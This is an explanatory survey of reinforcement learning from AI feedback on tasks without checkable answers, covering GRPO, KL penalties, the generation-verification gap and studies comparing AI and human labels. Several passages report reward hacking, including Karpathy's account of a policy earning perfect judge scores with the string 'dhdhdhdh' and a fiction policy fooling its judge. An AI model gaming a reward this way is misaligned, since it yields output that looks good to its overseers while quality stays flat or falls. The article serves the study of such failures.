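# Reinforcement learning from AI feedback on tasks without a checkable answer, and whether more compute alone improves the output

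## Training on a model's judgement, and the claim that compute is enough

Reinforcement learning trains a system by letting it act, scoring what it did, and making high-scoring behaviour more likely. With large language models, it has worked best where a program, called a checker, can do the scoring, for example by comparing a final answer in mathematics with the key or by running unit tests on code. Much of what people ask of language models has no checker. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that open-ended requests, such as creative writing, advice, brainstorming and explanations, make up 56.4% of real use. For these non-verifiable tasks, developers have a language model, called the judge, read each answer and score it. This practice is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF).

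RLAIF changes what a model writes, but researchers disagree about whether it improves the writing and whether more compute alone would keep improving it.

### A story has no answer key

Suppose a user asks for a 600-word story about a lighthouse keeper who opens a letter addressed to her predecessor. Many different stories could be good answers, but an answer key containing only one would give all the others a score of zero. Rewarding resemblance to that sample instead of an exact match doesn't help much, because the model would then earn its reward by imitating the sample.

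Unit tests do a little better, because a short program can count the words and search for "lighthouse" and "letter". But a bad story can pass these tests, and a good one can fail them because it never uses the word "lighthouse". Training on them would probably produce 600-word texts that contain the required words but aren't necessarily good stories.

Human readers don't fully settle the matter either. Motwani and colleagues cite earlier work in which agreement between expert annotators of creative writing was about 0.6, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. So there is some shared standard to measure, but it is imprecise. A passage that Willison (2026) posted on his weblog, about why coding tools had advanced so fast, similarly contrasts unit tests, which pass or fail, with writing, which is much harder to judge explicitly.

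### The training loop

Each turn of the loop starts with a prompt, here the request for the story. The policy (the model in training) writes several answers, called rollouts, and the judge scores each one. An update then changes the policy's weights to make high-scoring rollouts more likely and the others less likely.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, ran this loop with eight rollouts per prompt and judges that gave each one a score from 0 to 9. For the update they used GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which converts the score r of rollout i, in a group of G, into an "advantage":

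$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

If four lighthouse stories score 7, 6, 6 and 5, the mean is 6 and the standard deviation is about 0.71, so the advantages are +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. The update raises the probability of every token (word or piece of a word) in the first story and lowers the probability of every token in the last. It gives a story's opening sentence the same weight as its ending, regardless of which affected the score. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, criticized this as "sucking supervision through a straw" on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in October 2025.

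Because only differences within the group count, a judge that scores every story two points too high does no harm. But dividing by the group's standard deviation gives scores of 6.1, 6.0, 6.0 and 5.9 exactly the same advantages as 7, 6, 6 and 5, so a group of stories that the judge could barely separate changes the policy as much as a group with a clear winner. If those small differences are noise, the policy trains on noise. Motwani and colleagues used Dr. GRPO, a variant that subtracts the mean but skips the division.

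GRPO also limits how far one update can go. It compares each token's new probability with its old one and gives no further credit once the ratio leaves a set band (0.8 to 1.3 in the settings that Liu and colleagues report). Many small steps can still carry the policy a long way, though, and KL divergence measures how far it has gone in total:

$$D_{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{ref}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{ref}(y \mid x)\right]$$

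Here x is the prompt, y is an answer, π_θ is the current policy and π_ref is the model that training started from. The value is zero when the two models are identical and grows as the policy puts more probability on texts that the starting model would hardly ever have written. A KL penalty subtracts β times this value from the training objective, so a story unlike those the starting model usually writes needs a higher score to offset the penalty. The penalty makes sense if the judge is most reliable on text that looks like the starting model's.

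Both groups ended up without a penalty for moving away from the starting model, which also discourages the model from writing stories unlike the starting model's. Liu and colleagues set the penalty's coefficient, β, to zero after finding that it didn't improve performance. When Motwani and colleagues added a penalty to their method, the share of comparisons that the trained model won against its starting model fell from 73.9% to 50.5%, or about even, on one fiction benchmark and from 69.3% to 55.0% on another.

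### Training reward and quality

The training loop raises the reward, but no term in the formula represents what the user wanted, which was a good story. With a checker, the gap between reward and quality is usually small, though careless unit tests can make it large. The gap is unknown when a judge gives the reward, and it must be measured by a source that took no part in the training. That source can be human readers or a reference judge, which is a stronger or independent model used only to grade the trained policy.

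Liu and colleagues compared the training reward with grades from a larger model. They had gpt-oss-120b, a large open-weight model, grade a large set of answers, then trained small judges of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to reproduce its grades. The small judges supplied the training reward, and gpt-oss-120b graded the finished policies on 1,000 prompts not used in training. If the small judge's scores and the large model's grades both rise, the training reward has tracked something beyond the small judge's quirks. If only the small judge's scores rise, the policy has learned reward hacking, which means it raises the training reward while quality stays the same or falls. Motwani and colleagues found this second pattern in fiction. The training reward rose nearly to its maximum, but the win rate against the starting model did not consistently improve.

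A reference judge is still a model, so a policy can learn to fool it too, as happened to gpt-oss-120b. The judge's grades are therefore weaker evidence of quality than one would like.

### From human verdicts to model verdicts

Before developers used model judges, they paid annotators to read two answers to the same prompt and mark the one they preferred. Developers then trained a reward model on thousands of these choices. A model was therefore already scoring answers during reinforcement learning, but it was imitating human choices, which contained information the policy lacked about which of its answers readers liked.

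Training produces too many answers for people to score as it runs. Liu and colleagues trained for up to 1,200 steps with a batch size of 1,024, in about 120 hours. Even if the batch size counts single answers rather than prompts with eight answers each, that makes 1.2 million answers, or about a thousand every six minutes. At a minute per answer, about 170 people would have to score answers without a break for five days. By comparison, Motwani and colleagues hired three professional annotators, who made 500 comparisons each, to evaluate one finished model. Developers therefore collect human verdicts in advance, on answers that some model gave before training. Those answers may look little like the ones the policy gives 800 steps later.

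A model judge can score the policy's current answers at every step, an idea that goes back to Anthropic's Constitutional AI of 2022. This replaces spending on wages with spending on hardware. Liu and colleagues used 32 graphics processors for the policy and another 32 for their reasoning judges (judges that write out their thinking before they give a verdict), and they note that such a judge can take at least as much compute as the policy. The judge receives no new information about readers, so it can contribute only what is already in its weights or instructions. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) lists several faults that earlier research found in model judges: overconfidence, sensitivity to the order in which the options appear, and single tokens that can fool the judge. Tired human annotators make mistakes too, but many of those are scattered, while a judge tends to repeat the same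 mistake, which the policy can learn to exploit during training.

### Four ways to spend more

The claim under test is that, once a model judge is in place, more compute alone improves the output. "Alone" means with no new human labels, reference answers or real-world outcomes, such as whether a patient recovered or a reader finished the book. Human judgement already in the judge's weights doesn't count as new. A list of criteria that someone writes once, before training, is a borderline case. It fits the definition because it doesn't label any particular answer, but it is still human knowledge, so a success that depends on it is weaker evidence for the claim.

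The claim comes in four versions, which can be true or false separately.

1. Train the policy longer. The judge stays as it is and the loop runs for more steps. The risk is that the policy drifts towards text on which the judge's scores mean little.
2. Use a larger judge. The hope is that a model with more parameters reads better and is harder to fool.
3. Let the judge think longer. It can write out more reasoning per verdict, or give several verdicts on the same answer for averaging. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) reports that judges improve with repeated evaluation, and also with finer score scales and with criteria split into parts. Its evidence concerns picking the best of several finished outputs, which is an easier test than supplying the reward for a thousand steps of training.
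4. Draw more samples. A larger group of rollouts gives each update more to compare. Outside training, a system can write many answers and hand over only the one that the judge ranks highest. More samples make it likelier that a really good story is among them, and likelier too that one of them happens to fool the judge.

Longer training uses more policy compute, while a larger judge or longer judging uses more judge compute. Sampling more stories uses more of both, and the compute for judging can grow faster than the compute for writing. If the judge compares every pair of stories, going from eight stories to sixteen raises the number of comparisons from 28 to 120.

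### Sutton's lesson and Wei's law

The classic argument for compute is Richard Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), which looks back over seventy years of AI research and concludes that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". Sutton describes a recurring pattern in which researchers build their own understanding of a subject into a system, which helps at first and is satisfying to do. Then progress levels off, and a cruder method that can use more computation overtakes it. His examples are chess, where massive search beat Kasparov in 1997; Go, where search and self-play did the same two decades later; speech recognition, where statistical models beat systems that encoded knowledge of words and the vocal tract; and computer vision. Sutton attributes the pattern to computation getting cheaper. Researchers favour clever shortcuts because the computation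 available during a project is roughly fixed, but a few years later vastly more is available. He expects two methods, search and learning, to keep scaling.

RLAIF combines search (many rollouts) with learning (the update), so it seems to fit what Sutton recommends, while a hand-written list of what makes fiction good resembles what he warns against. But each of his examples had a dependable score from the start. The rules of chess determine who won, and in speech recognition somebody knew which words the speaker had said. More computation meant more search against a fixed target, and the essay doesn't discuss what happens when the target is itself a flawed learned model. One can reply, in Sutton's spirit, that a judge is also a product of large-scale learning and will improve as computation gets cheaper. That reply is fair, but it depends on the second and third versions of the claim being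 true, rather than the first.

Jason Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* argues that the ease of training AI on a task is "proportional to how verifiable the task is". It breaks verifiability into five properties: everyone agrees on what a good solution is, a solution can be checked in seconds, many can be checked at once, the check correlates tightly with real quality, and solutions can be ranked rather than just passed or failed. A model judge easily provides three of these for the lighthouse story, since it is quick, runs in parallel and can rank. It does not make readers agree on what a good story is, and how tightly its judgements correlate with real quality is in dispute.

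Wei adds that some tasks are harder to check than to do. Fact-checking every statement in an essay can take longer than writing it, and anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a second, but finding out whether it is healthy would take years. He also says that preparing an answer key or a good set of test cases can make checking easier. It is an open question whether anyone can prepare something comparable for a story.

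Wei's evidence is weaker than the word "law" suggests. He observes that AI has solved most benchmarks and that most benchmarks are easy to verify, but he also notes that a hard-to-verify benchmark would be unlikely to become popular. The record therefore contains few of the cases that could count against him. He is also closer to Sutton than he appears, because he thinks virtually anything measurable can be optimized, which is nearly Sutton's view with measurability as a condition. They would disagree about a judge's score only if one of them accepted it as a measurement and the other did not.

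### Can a judge's score bear the weight?

Karpathy has given the bluntest "no" to this narrower question. His general position is close to Wei's. In a post that Willison (2025) reproduced, he wrote that a task suits this kind of training if one can restart it, attempt it many times efficiently, and reward each attempt automatically. A judge technically meets the last condition. But he told Patel that judges are enormous networks and therefore "gameable", and that a policy trained against one will almost certainly find inputs that break it. He described a run in which a judge was grading solutions to mathematics problems and the reward suddenly became perfect. The solutions began sensibly but then turned into "dhdhdhdh", which received full marks even though the string had never appeared in the judge's training. He said developers can add that string to the judge's training data with a score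 of zero, but other inputs will break the new judge. He thought such inputs probably get harder to find with each round, but said he wasn't sure. He estimated that such training works for perhaps 10 or 20 steps, but not for 100 or 1,000.

Taken literally, the estimate has not held up. Motwani and colleagues report gains that continue past 1,000 steps, using a frozen copy of the starting model as the judge and no human annotation or stronger teacher. They conclude that where judging is easier than writing, "it is possible to use this asymmetry as training signal for scalable self-improvement". Their gains also grew with model size. The trained model won 54.6% of comparisons with its starting model at 0.6 billion parameters and 75.2% at 14 billion. They take this as a sign that the method will work even better on frontier models, though that is a large extrapolation from 14 billion parameters.

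But their result does not show that compute alone is enough. They had the judge compare rollouts in pairs, and every 100 steps they added a new criterion from a handwritten list. When they kept the whole list fixed and had a judge give absolute scores, progress stalled within a few hundred steps. The extra training helped because the reward kept changing, so the result does not refute Karpathy's mechanism, even though his numbers were wrong.

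Karpathy sounded more hopeful in April 2026. In the *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary*, a transcript that he had a language model tidy up, he says that almost everything can be made verifiable to some extent, and that even for writing one can imagine a council of model judges producing something reasonable. He later complains that models write code that works but is bloated and awkward. He guesses that their training includes no reward for aesthetics, or not a good enough one, and he sees no fundamental obstacle to fixing that. If he is right about the cause, training longer on the current reward would not fix the problem.

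## Why judging may be easier than producing

In the fiction experiments of Motwani and colleagues, the judge was a frozen copy of the starting model, so at first it could write no better than the policy it was judging. Training on its verdicts can help only if the model can recognize a better story than it usually writes. Many people can tell a gripping novel from a dull one without being able to write either, but the same may not hold for a given model on a given task. Researchers can test this without any training by having the model write several answers and pick one, then checking whether its pick is better than a random one.

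### The generation-verification gap

Motwani and colleagues turn this test into a definition. Let Q(x, y) be the quality, between 0 and 1, of answer y to prompt x. The model's generative ability is the expected quality of a single answer:

$$\bar{G} = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\left[Q(x,y)\right]$$

For its self-verification ability, the model writes N independent answers, ranks them itself and submits the one it ranks first, y with index i*:

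$$\bar{V}^{(N)} = \mathbb{E}\left[Q(x, y_{i^*})\right]$$

The generation-verification gap is the average quality of the outputs a model picks as the best of N, minus the average quality of all its outputs. A model is said to have a gap if this difference is positive for some N. Suppose a model's lighthouse stories average 0.50 in quality, and the ones it picks from sets of eight average 0.56. Its gap at N = 8 is then 0.06. A model that picked at random would have a gap of zero, and one that tended to pick its worse stories would have a negative gap.

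A test of this on fiction used Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, two small open-weight models. Each model wrote N stories per prompt, compared every pair, and picked the story that won most often. GPT-5.2, a much stronger model from OpenAI, then compared that pick with each of five held-out stories for the same prompt. The picks won more than half of these comparisons from N = 2 onwards. The win rate rose with N and was higher for Qwen3-8B than for Qwen3-4B at every N.

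So the gap exists in fiction, at least when GPT-5.2 is the judge. But language models may share tastes that readers don't. If Qwen and GPT-5.2 both favour ornate prose, GPT-5.2 will prefer Qwen's picks even if no reader does. Results from two model sizes are also weak evidence that the gap grows with scale.

Motwani and colleagues argue informally that a model may judge better than it writes because writing requires a larger search. A writer has to find one good text among an enormous number of possible ones, while a judge only has to reach a verdict on a finished text. Anyone with a judge can build a writer by generating candidates and testing each one, so the two tasks differ in how much searching they require. Motwani and colleagues think the difference is larger for fiction, because a story should be new as well as good, and the search has to move away from familiar solutions without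 losing quality.

### What a judge of a given skill is worth

A small model of the situation shows how much selection can achieve. Let the quality of the policy's answers follow a standard normal distribution, so that 0 is an average answer and 1 is an answer one standard deviation better. Let the judge's score S also be standard normal, and jointly normal with quality, with correlation r. Then one can write

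$$Q = rS + \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\varepsilon$$

where ε is noise that has nothing to do with the score. Picking the answer with the highest score selects for a large S and leaves the average of ε at zero. The expected gain is therefore r times the expected maximum of N standard normal draws, which is about 0.56 for two draws, 1.42 for eight and 2.34 for 64.

| Correlation r | Gain at N = 2 | Gain at N = 8 | Gain at N = 64 |
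|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.11 | 0.28 | 0.47 |
| 0.5 | 0.28 | 0.71 | 1.17 |
| 0.82 | 0.46 | 1.17 | 1.92 |
| 1 | 0.56 | 1.42 | 2.34 |

At r = 0.5, going from eight samples to 64 raises the gain from 0.71 to 1.17. Keeping eight samples and improving the judge to r = 0.82 has the same effect. Adding samples also has diminishing returns, and at r = 0.5 the next eightfold increase, to 512, adds only about 0.35. At r = 0, more samples don't help because the judge is picking at random.

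Under the same model, with r = 0.5, the better-scored of two answers beats a fresh sample about 58% of the time, and the best-scored of eight does so about 70% of the time. Any positive correlation gives a win rate above 50%. The fiction test therefore shows that the judges have some skill, but a win rate just over 50% could come from judges with very little.

*FrontierFinance* (2026), a benchmark of long financial tasks, measured a correlation of 0.204 between a model judge's grades and those of human experts, which rose to 0.627 with a structured rubric. Using these correlations as r in the example, eight samples give a gain of 0.89 with the rubric, while the same gain without it would require roughly 100,000 samples. In *Agentic Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Auditable Commercial Registry Analysis* (2026), GPT-5's correctness scores correlated with manual labels at 0.721, though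 the audit covered only 40 judgements and excluded uncertain cases from the statistics.

Such figures probably overstate how well the judge can select the best answer, because they come from answers that range from good to terrible, which are easy to tell apart. For selection, the relevant correlation is the one among answers that one model gave to the same prompt. Those answers tend to be similar, so r may be much lower. The example also assumes that quality keeps rising linearly with score, however high the score goes. If the highest scores belong to answers that fool the judge, drawing more samples will eventually make the selected answer worse.

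Motwani and colleagues derive a similar result without assuming normal distributions. For N = 2 they show that the gap is a product:

$$\text{Gap}(\pi) = \mu(\pi)\,\nu(\pi)$$

Here μ is the average difference in quality between two of the policy's answers, and ν is how much more often than chance the judge prefers the better one, with larger differences in quality counting for more. (In the normal example, μ is about 1.13 and ν is r/2.) The product falls to zero if the policy's answers all become equally good or equally bad, or if the judge can no longer tell them apart. It turns negative if the policy starts producing answers that the judge overrates, so that the judge prefers the worse of two answers on average.

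They also connect the gap to training. Suppose each answer's reward is its chance of beating another answer from the current policy, and suppose an idealized update with a small step size η. Then expected quality changes by

$$\bar{G}(\pi_{t+1}) - \bar{G}(\pi_t) \approx \frac{\eta}{2}\,\text{Gap}(\pi_t)$$

A positive gap implies that a small enough step improves the policy's single answers, so users no longer need many samples per request. But the gap on the right-hand side is that of the current policy, so a gap measured before training guarantees improvement only for the first small step. For each later step, the judge must still be accurate on the answers the policy produces at that point.

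### Tasks with and without a gap

When a task has a checker, researchers can measure the gap between judging and producing against known answers instead of another model's opinion. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) did this in *Mind the Gap* for several families of open-weight models. Each model gave 128 answers per prompt and scored every one, for example by writing a justification followed by a mark from 1 to 10. The researchers then compared the accuracy of the high-scoring answers with that of all the answers.

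They also defined a relative gap, which divides the improvement by the largest improvement possible. A rise from 60% to 70% is a gain of 10 percentage points out of a possible 40, or a quarter. This adjustment matters because a model that is already 99% accurate can gain at most one point, and its few remaining errors are probably subtle.

On school mathematics, the smallest models had no gap under nearly every scoring method, although they solved a fair number of problems. With a stable scoring method, the relative gap grew steadily with pre-training compute, and Song and colleagues conjecture that it grows linearly with the logarithm of that compute. The absolute gap showed no similar trend, probably because scaling up a model that judges itself improves both the writer and the judge. When they varied the two separately, a more capable judge widened the gap, and a more capable writer narrowed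 it because the errors became harder to detect.

On trivia questions, by contrast, the largest Qwen-2 model (72 billion parameters) gained less than one point over its 41% accuracy when its answers were filtered by its own scores, and the smaller models did no better. This makes sense if answering a trivia question takes knowledge and almost no search. A model that has never encountered the date of a treaty can't find it by writing 128 guesses, and it can't recognize the right guess either.

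Even when judging is easier than producing in theory, as the search argument holds, a particular model may be bad at judging. Sudoku is an example. Computer scientists have shown that solving generalized Sudoku is hard in the worst case, while checking a filled grid is easy. On 4-by-4 puzzles, the 72-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 8.8% to 25.8%, but the 7-billion model and the smaller ones in the same family gained nothing, even though checking a grid only means looking for repeated digits. Song and colleagues suggest that these models had seen plenty of checked mathematics in pre-training but very little checked Sudoku. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so the exact sizes are no guide to current ones.

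### Can a closed loop learn anything?

One objection is that if a model writes the answers, judges them and then trains on its own judgments, it receives no outside information, so it is unclear how it could end up knowing more.

The data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, makes the objection precise. Let W be some fact about the world, such as which ending readers of the lighthouse story would prefer. Let θ be the model's weights before training and θ′ its weights afterwards. If the prompts reveal nothing about W, then θ′ depends on W only through θ, and

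$$I(W;\theta') \le I(W;\theta)$$

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. Training can lose information about W but can't add any. The result holds for any amount of compute.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, accept the theorem but deny that it settles the matter. They argue that a model may hold "hidden knowledge" that is hard to extract, and that extracting it is "a computational phenomenon rather than a statistical one". For example, the number 8,633 fully determines its prime factors, so learning that they are 89 and 97 adds no information in the theorem's sense, but the calculation still helps somebody who needs the factors. The theorem limits the information in a model's weights, but users care about what the model does with that information.

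They call the process sharpening. Define a self-reward, which is any score that the model computes for its own answers. Sharpening then shifts probability towards the answers with the highest self-reward. One version draws many answers, keeps the best-scoring one for each prompt and fine-tunes the model on those. Another uses reinforcement learning with a KL penalty of weight β, whose exact solution is

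$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{base}(y \mid x)\, \exp\left(r_{self}(y \mid x)/\beta\right)$$

The theorems concern the simplest self-reward, the log-probability that the model gives to the whole answer. Calculating it for a finished answer takes little compute, but finding the answer that maximizes it is intractable in the worst case, so here too judging can be easier than producing. With this self-reward and β = 1, the formula squares every probability and rescales the results to total 100%. Probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% become about 78%, 20% and 2%.

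Sharpening improves the model if the 60% answer is correct, but otherwise makes it more reliably wrong. It therefore helps only when answers with higher self-reward tend to be better, as they often are in mathematics. Huang and colleagues found that correct solutions from the small model Phi-3.5-Mini had noticeably higher probability than incorrect ones. Across seven models and six tasks, choosing the most probable of 50 answers often beat the usual method of picking the most likely token at each step.

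This self-reward is less promising for fiction. The most probable story about a lighthouse keeper is presumably the one most like the others, which conflicts with the demand for novelty. A judge that reads the story might do better. The definition of sharpening allows such a judge, but the theorems don't cover it.

The starting model also has to give good answers often enough for sampling to find them, a condition called coverage. If one story in a thousand is excellent, 50 samples will include an excellent one only about 5% of the time, so there is usually no excellent story to reward. Huang and colleagues prove that reinforcement learning can in principle get around this requirement by deliberately exploring unusual answers.

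The reply refutes the claim that a closed loop can't improve anything, but it doesn't show that the improvement can go on for long. Song and colleagues have evidence that it runs out. They repeated the cycle of answering, scoring and training with Qwen-1.5 models of 7 to 72 billion parameters. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, and this didn't take noticeably longer with larger models. The models became more likely to solve a problem in a few attempts but less likely to solve it in many. This suggests that training had removed rare correct answers along with the wrong ones, which is the loss of diversity that drives μ towards zero.

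After the first round, the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models improved by more than their gap could explain. The extra gain came from learning to put the answer in the required format, not from better reasoning.

The fiction result, with gains past 1,000 steps, need not contradict the results from filtering and retraining, because a step of reinforcement learning is a different unit from a round of filtering and retraining. The fiction training also had a little human input, since people had written its criteria.

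### A detour through a reward model

Developers who have human labels can train the policy directly on people's choices between answers, or they can first train a reward model on those choices and then use it to train the policy. In practice, the second method usually produces better models. This is puzzling because, by the data-processing inequality, the reward model can't contain more information about human taste than the labels did, so the extra step seems to add nothing.

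In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) proved that training a policy directly on preference labels and training it through a reward model lead to the same policy, if the policy and the reward model can represent the same set of preferences and the optimization is exact. They then compared the two methods on summarization with Pythia, a family of small open-weight models, using the same labels, starting point and optimizer. For the reward-model method, they drew 25 summaries per prompt, had the reward model rank them, and trained the policy on the top and bottom ones. This method still won, with GPT-4o as the reference judge. It also improved policies that had already trained directly on the labels, with no new human data.

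More training data does not seem to explain the benefit of training against a learned judge, since almost tripling the number of prompts barely changed the result. The explanation that held up in tests is that judging is simpler than producing. A rule for recognizing a good summary may be simple enough for a network to learn from limited data. Training the policy against that rule limits the search to policies that are best by some simple rule, while training directly on the labels searches among all policies, including many that fit the labels for complicated and wrong reasons.

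Consistent with this, a reward model much smaller than the policy was almost as good at choosing the best of several summaries, and one much larger than the policy gave no discernible improvement. Swamy and colleagues claim only that they found less evidence against this explanation than against the others. Their result makes the reply to the closed-loop objection more concrete, since extra computation got more out of a fixed set of labels. But the labels came from humans, so the result doesn't show that a model could have done without them.

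### Grading questions the judge cannot answer

The trivia result suggests that a model can't recognize a correct answer if it doesn't know the answer itself. Krumdick and colleagues (2025) examined this in *No Free Labels*, using 1,200 model responses that human annotators marked as correct or incorrect. Some of the questions come from a new finance benchmark, which includes tasks such as comparing the cost, equity and consolidation methods of reporting one company's stake in another. According to OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis*, a vendor's summary of the work, judges did poorly on questions they couldn't answer themselves. Giving them a human-written reference answer greatly improved their agreement with the annotators.

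This limits self-judging, because the questions a model can't answer are the ones on which it most needs to improve. Self-judging may still help on questions the model sometimes gets right, since its samples include correct answers and it may have enough relevant knowledge to rate them above the incorrect ones.

There is some evidence that reference answers help strong judges as well as weak ones, even though stronger judges should know more answers themselves. In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked eleven open-weight judges which of two responses was better and counted how often the choice matched that of human annotators, with 50% being chance. The judges averaged 73.7% without a reference answer and 79.1% with one written by GPT-4o, which was stronger than any of them. GPT-4o itself judged better when it received high-quality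 references written by people.

References that the judges wrote themselves helped little, raising agreement from 72.3% to 73.3% in an older prompt format, which is within the margin of error. This would be expected if the judges lacked knowledge, but it isn't conclusive, because GPT-4o's references raised agreement to only 74.0% in the same format. The large gain came when Shi and colleagues also gave the judges detailed instructions for using the reference.

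A theoretical result suggests that the difficulty will persist as judges get stronger. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* examines the use of a small number of true labels to correct a judge's biases. If the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no correction method can cut the number of true labels needed by more than half. A copy of the policy used as its own judge is usually no more accurate than the policy, however capable both are. The theorem concerns measuring a model rather than training it, so it doesn't rule out self-improvement. But a developer who uses the same judge to check for improvement would still need at least half as many true labels as without the judge.

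All this evidence is about correctness, and a story has no correct answer that the judge needs to know. Other non-verifiable tasks do depend on the judge's knowledge. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025) reports that a model's grades on a Polish legal qualifying exam differed substantially from those of the human examiners. Judging medical conversations requires expert knowledge for some questions but not for others. Motwani and colleagues count "does the response list all side effects of any suggested treatment?" among the criteria that are easier to verify. A judge can easily see whether an answer lists side effects, but it has to know the drug to tell whether the list is complete.

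## How a judge's verdict becomes a reward

Reinforcement learning needs a number for every rollout, so developers must convert the judge's verdict into one. In the first RLAIF systems, a judge compared pairs of answers before policy training began, a second model learned to predict those comparisons, and the second model's score became the reward. In newer systems, the judge reads the rollouts directly while the policy trains.

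### Constitutional AI

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, wanted to train an assistant to handle harmful requests well without human labels of harmful answers. They wrote 16 principles, which they called a constitution. They then prompted a model trained only to be helpful with requests designed to provoke harmful answers, and had it criticize and rewrite each answer using a randomly chosen principle. Fine-tuning on the rewrites produced a starting policy.

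In the next stage, RLAIF, the starting policy wrote two answers to each harmful prompt. A judge read both along with one principle, such as choosing what "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say", and had to reply A or B. Bai and colleagues took the probability the judge gave each letter and rescaled the two to add up to 1, which produced the label. If the judge gave A a probability of 0.6 and B 0.2, the label was 0.75 for A and 0.25 for B. These soft labels worked much better than all-or-nothing ones.

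They then trained a preference model, which scores any single answer, on 182,831 of these comparisons and 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness. Its score was the reward. Because humans still made the helpfulness comparisons, AI feedback replaced human labels only for harmlessness.

Crowdworkers who chatted with the finished models found the model trained this way significantly more harmless than those trained on human feedback, with little loss of helpfulness. Some of that advantage may come from the instructions. Bai and colleagues told these crowdworkers to prefer answers that engage with a sensitive question over evasive ones, but the older human labels had probably rewarded evasiveness, so the human-feedback models had learned a different standard from the one in the test. When trained for too long, the policy began adding stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared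 for" to most of its answers to harmful prompts.

### AI labels against human labels

In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) trained the smallest of Google's PaLM 2 language models with the same pipeline twice, once using human preference labels and once using labels from a judge, PaLM 2 Large. They ran the judge on each pair of answers in both orders and averaged the results, because judges, especially small ones, tend to favour an answer for its position.

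Human evaluators preferred the policy trained on AI labels to its fine-tuned starting model 71% of the time for summaries and 63% for helpful dialogue. They preferred the policy trained on human labels 73% and 64% of the time, and the differences between the two policies were not statistically significant. On harmful prompts, evaluators rated 88% of answers harmless from the policy trained on AI labels, 76% from the one trained on human labels and 64% from the starting model. Lee and colleagues estimate that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human labels. On another dataset, neither kind of feedback meaningfully improved the results after they corrected for answer length.

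They also report that the judge agreed with human preferences on 78% of summary pairs, while human annotators agree with each other on 73–77%. This comparison probably makes the judge look better than it is, because they tested it only on pairs where the annotators had been highly confident.

Because the reward model goes out of date as the policy changes, Lee and colleagues also tried dropping it and having the judge score every rollout during training. Both methods used the smallest PaLM 2 as the judge, and evaluators preferred the summaries from the policy trained on direct scores 60% of the time.

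On helpful dialogue, the direct judge was the same checkpoint as the starting policy, and human evaluators still preferred the trained policy 66% of the time. They saw this improvement even though the training loop used no stronger teacher and no new labels. The experiment doesn't show how long such a loop would keep improving the policy.

Later systems built on direct judging. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how AI feedback began as a substitute for preference labels and came to include judges that supply rewards in domains without checkers. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) describes training an NVIDIA model with a 235-billion-parameter reasoning judge that compares every pair of rollouts for each prompt.

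### From prompt to update

A current pipeline starts by giving the judge a prompt with the user's request, one or more rollouts, and instructions. In *RLLM*, a project at Meta, Whitehouse, Saha and colleagues told their judge to ignore the order and length of two answers and to score each from 0 to 10, with up to one decimal place. Developers can also add a rubric or a reference answer to the prompt.

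A program extracts the scores from the judge's output and discards the rest. If the judge writes a paragraph about a story's weak ending, that paragraph affects the policy only through the score.

The program then converts the verdicts into one reward per rollout, and GRPO turns the rewards into advantages for the update. The recipe in *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) leaves out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, as does the variant that Motwani and colleagues used.

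### Four stories, three conversions

Suppose the policy has written four lighthouse stories, A to D, and a judge gives each an integer score from 1 to 10. The simplest reward is that score. Say A, B and C get 7 and D gets 5.

The integer hides how close the judge came to writing a different one. A language model assigns a probability to every possible token before it writes one, so Lee and colleagues used the expected score:

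$$s(x,y) = \sum_{i=1}^{10} i\,P(i \mid x,y)$$

Here P(i | x, y) is the probability of score i, rescaled so that the ten probabilities add up to 1. If the judge gives story A a 60% chance of a 7 and a 40% chance of an 8, its expected score is 7.4. Suppose stories B, C and D have expected scores of 7.0, 6.6 and 5.0.

A pairwise judge can do without such a scale. It reads two stories and names the better one, and each story's reward is its win rate against the rest of the group:

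$$w_i = \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \neq i} v_{ij}$$

where v_ij is 1 if the judge prefers story i to story j and 0 if it prefers story j. If the verdicts follow the order of the expected scores, A wins all three of its comparisons, B two, C one and D none.

| Story | Integer score | Advantage | Expected score | Advantage | Win rate | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | +0.58 | 7.4 | +0.99 | 1.00 | +1.34 |
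| B | 7 | +0.58 | 7.0 | +0.55 | 0.67 | +0.45 |
| C | 7 | +0.58 | 6.6 | +0.11 | 0.33 | −0.45 |
| D | 5 | −1.73 | 5.0 | −1.65 | 0.00 | −1.34 |

For the expected scores, the mean is 6.5 and the standard deviation 0.91, so A's advantage is 0.9 divided by 0.91, or 0.99. The other columns work the same way.

Integer scores push the policy towards A, B and C equally, although the judge slightly preferred A. Expected scores recover that preference with no extra compute. The rewards differ more for story C. Both kinds of score make C more likely, because D's low score pulls the average below C's, while the win rate makes C less likely, because it lost to two of the other three stories.

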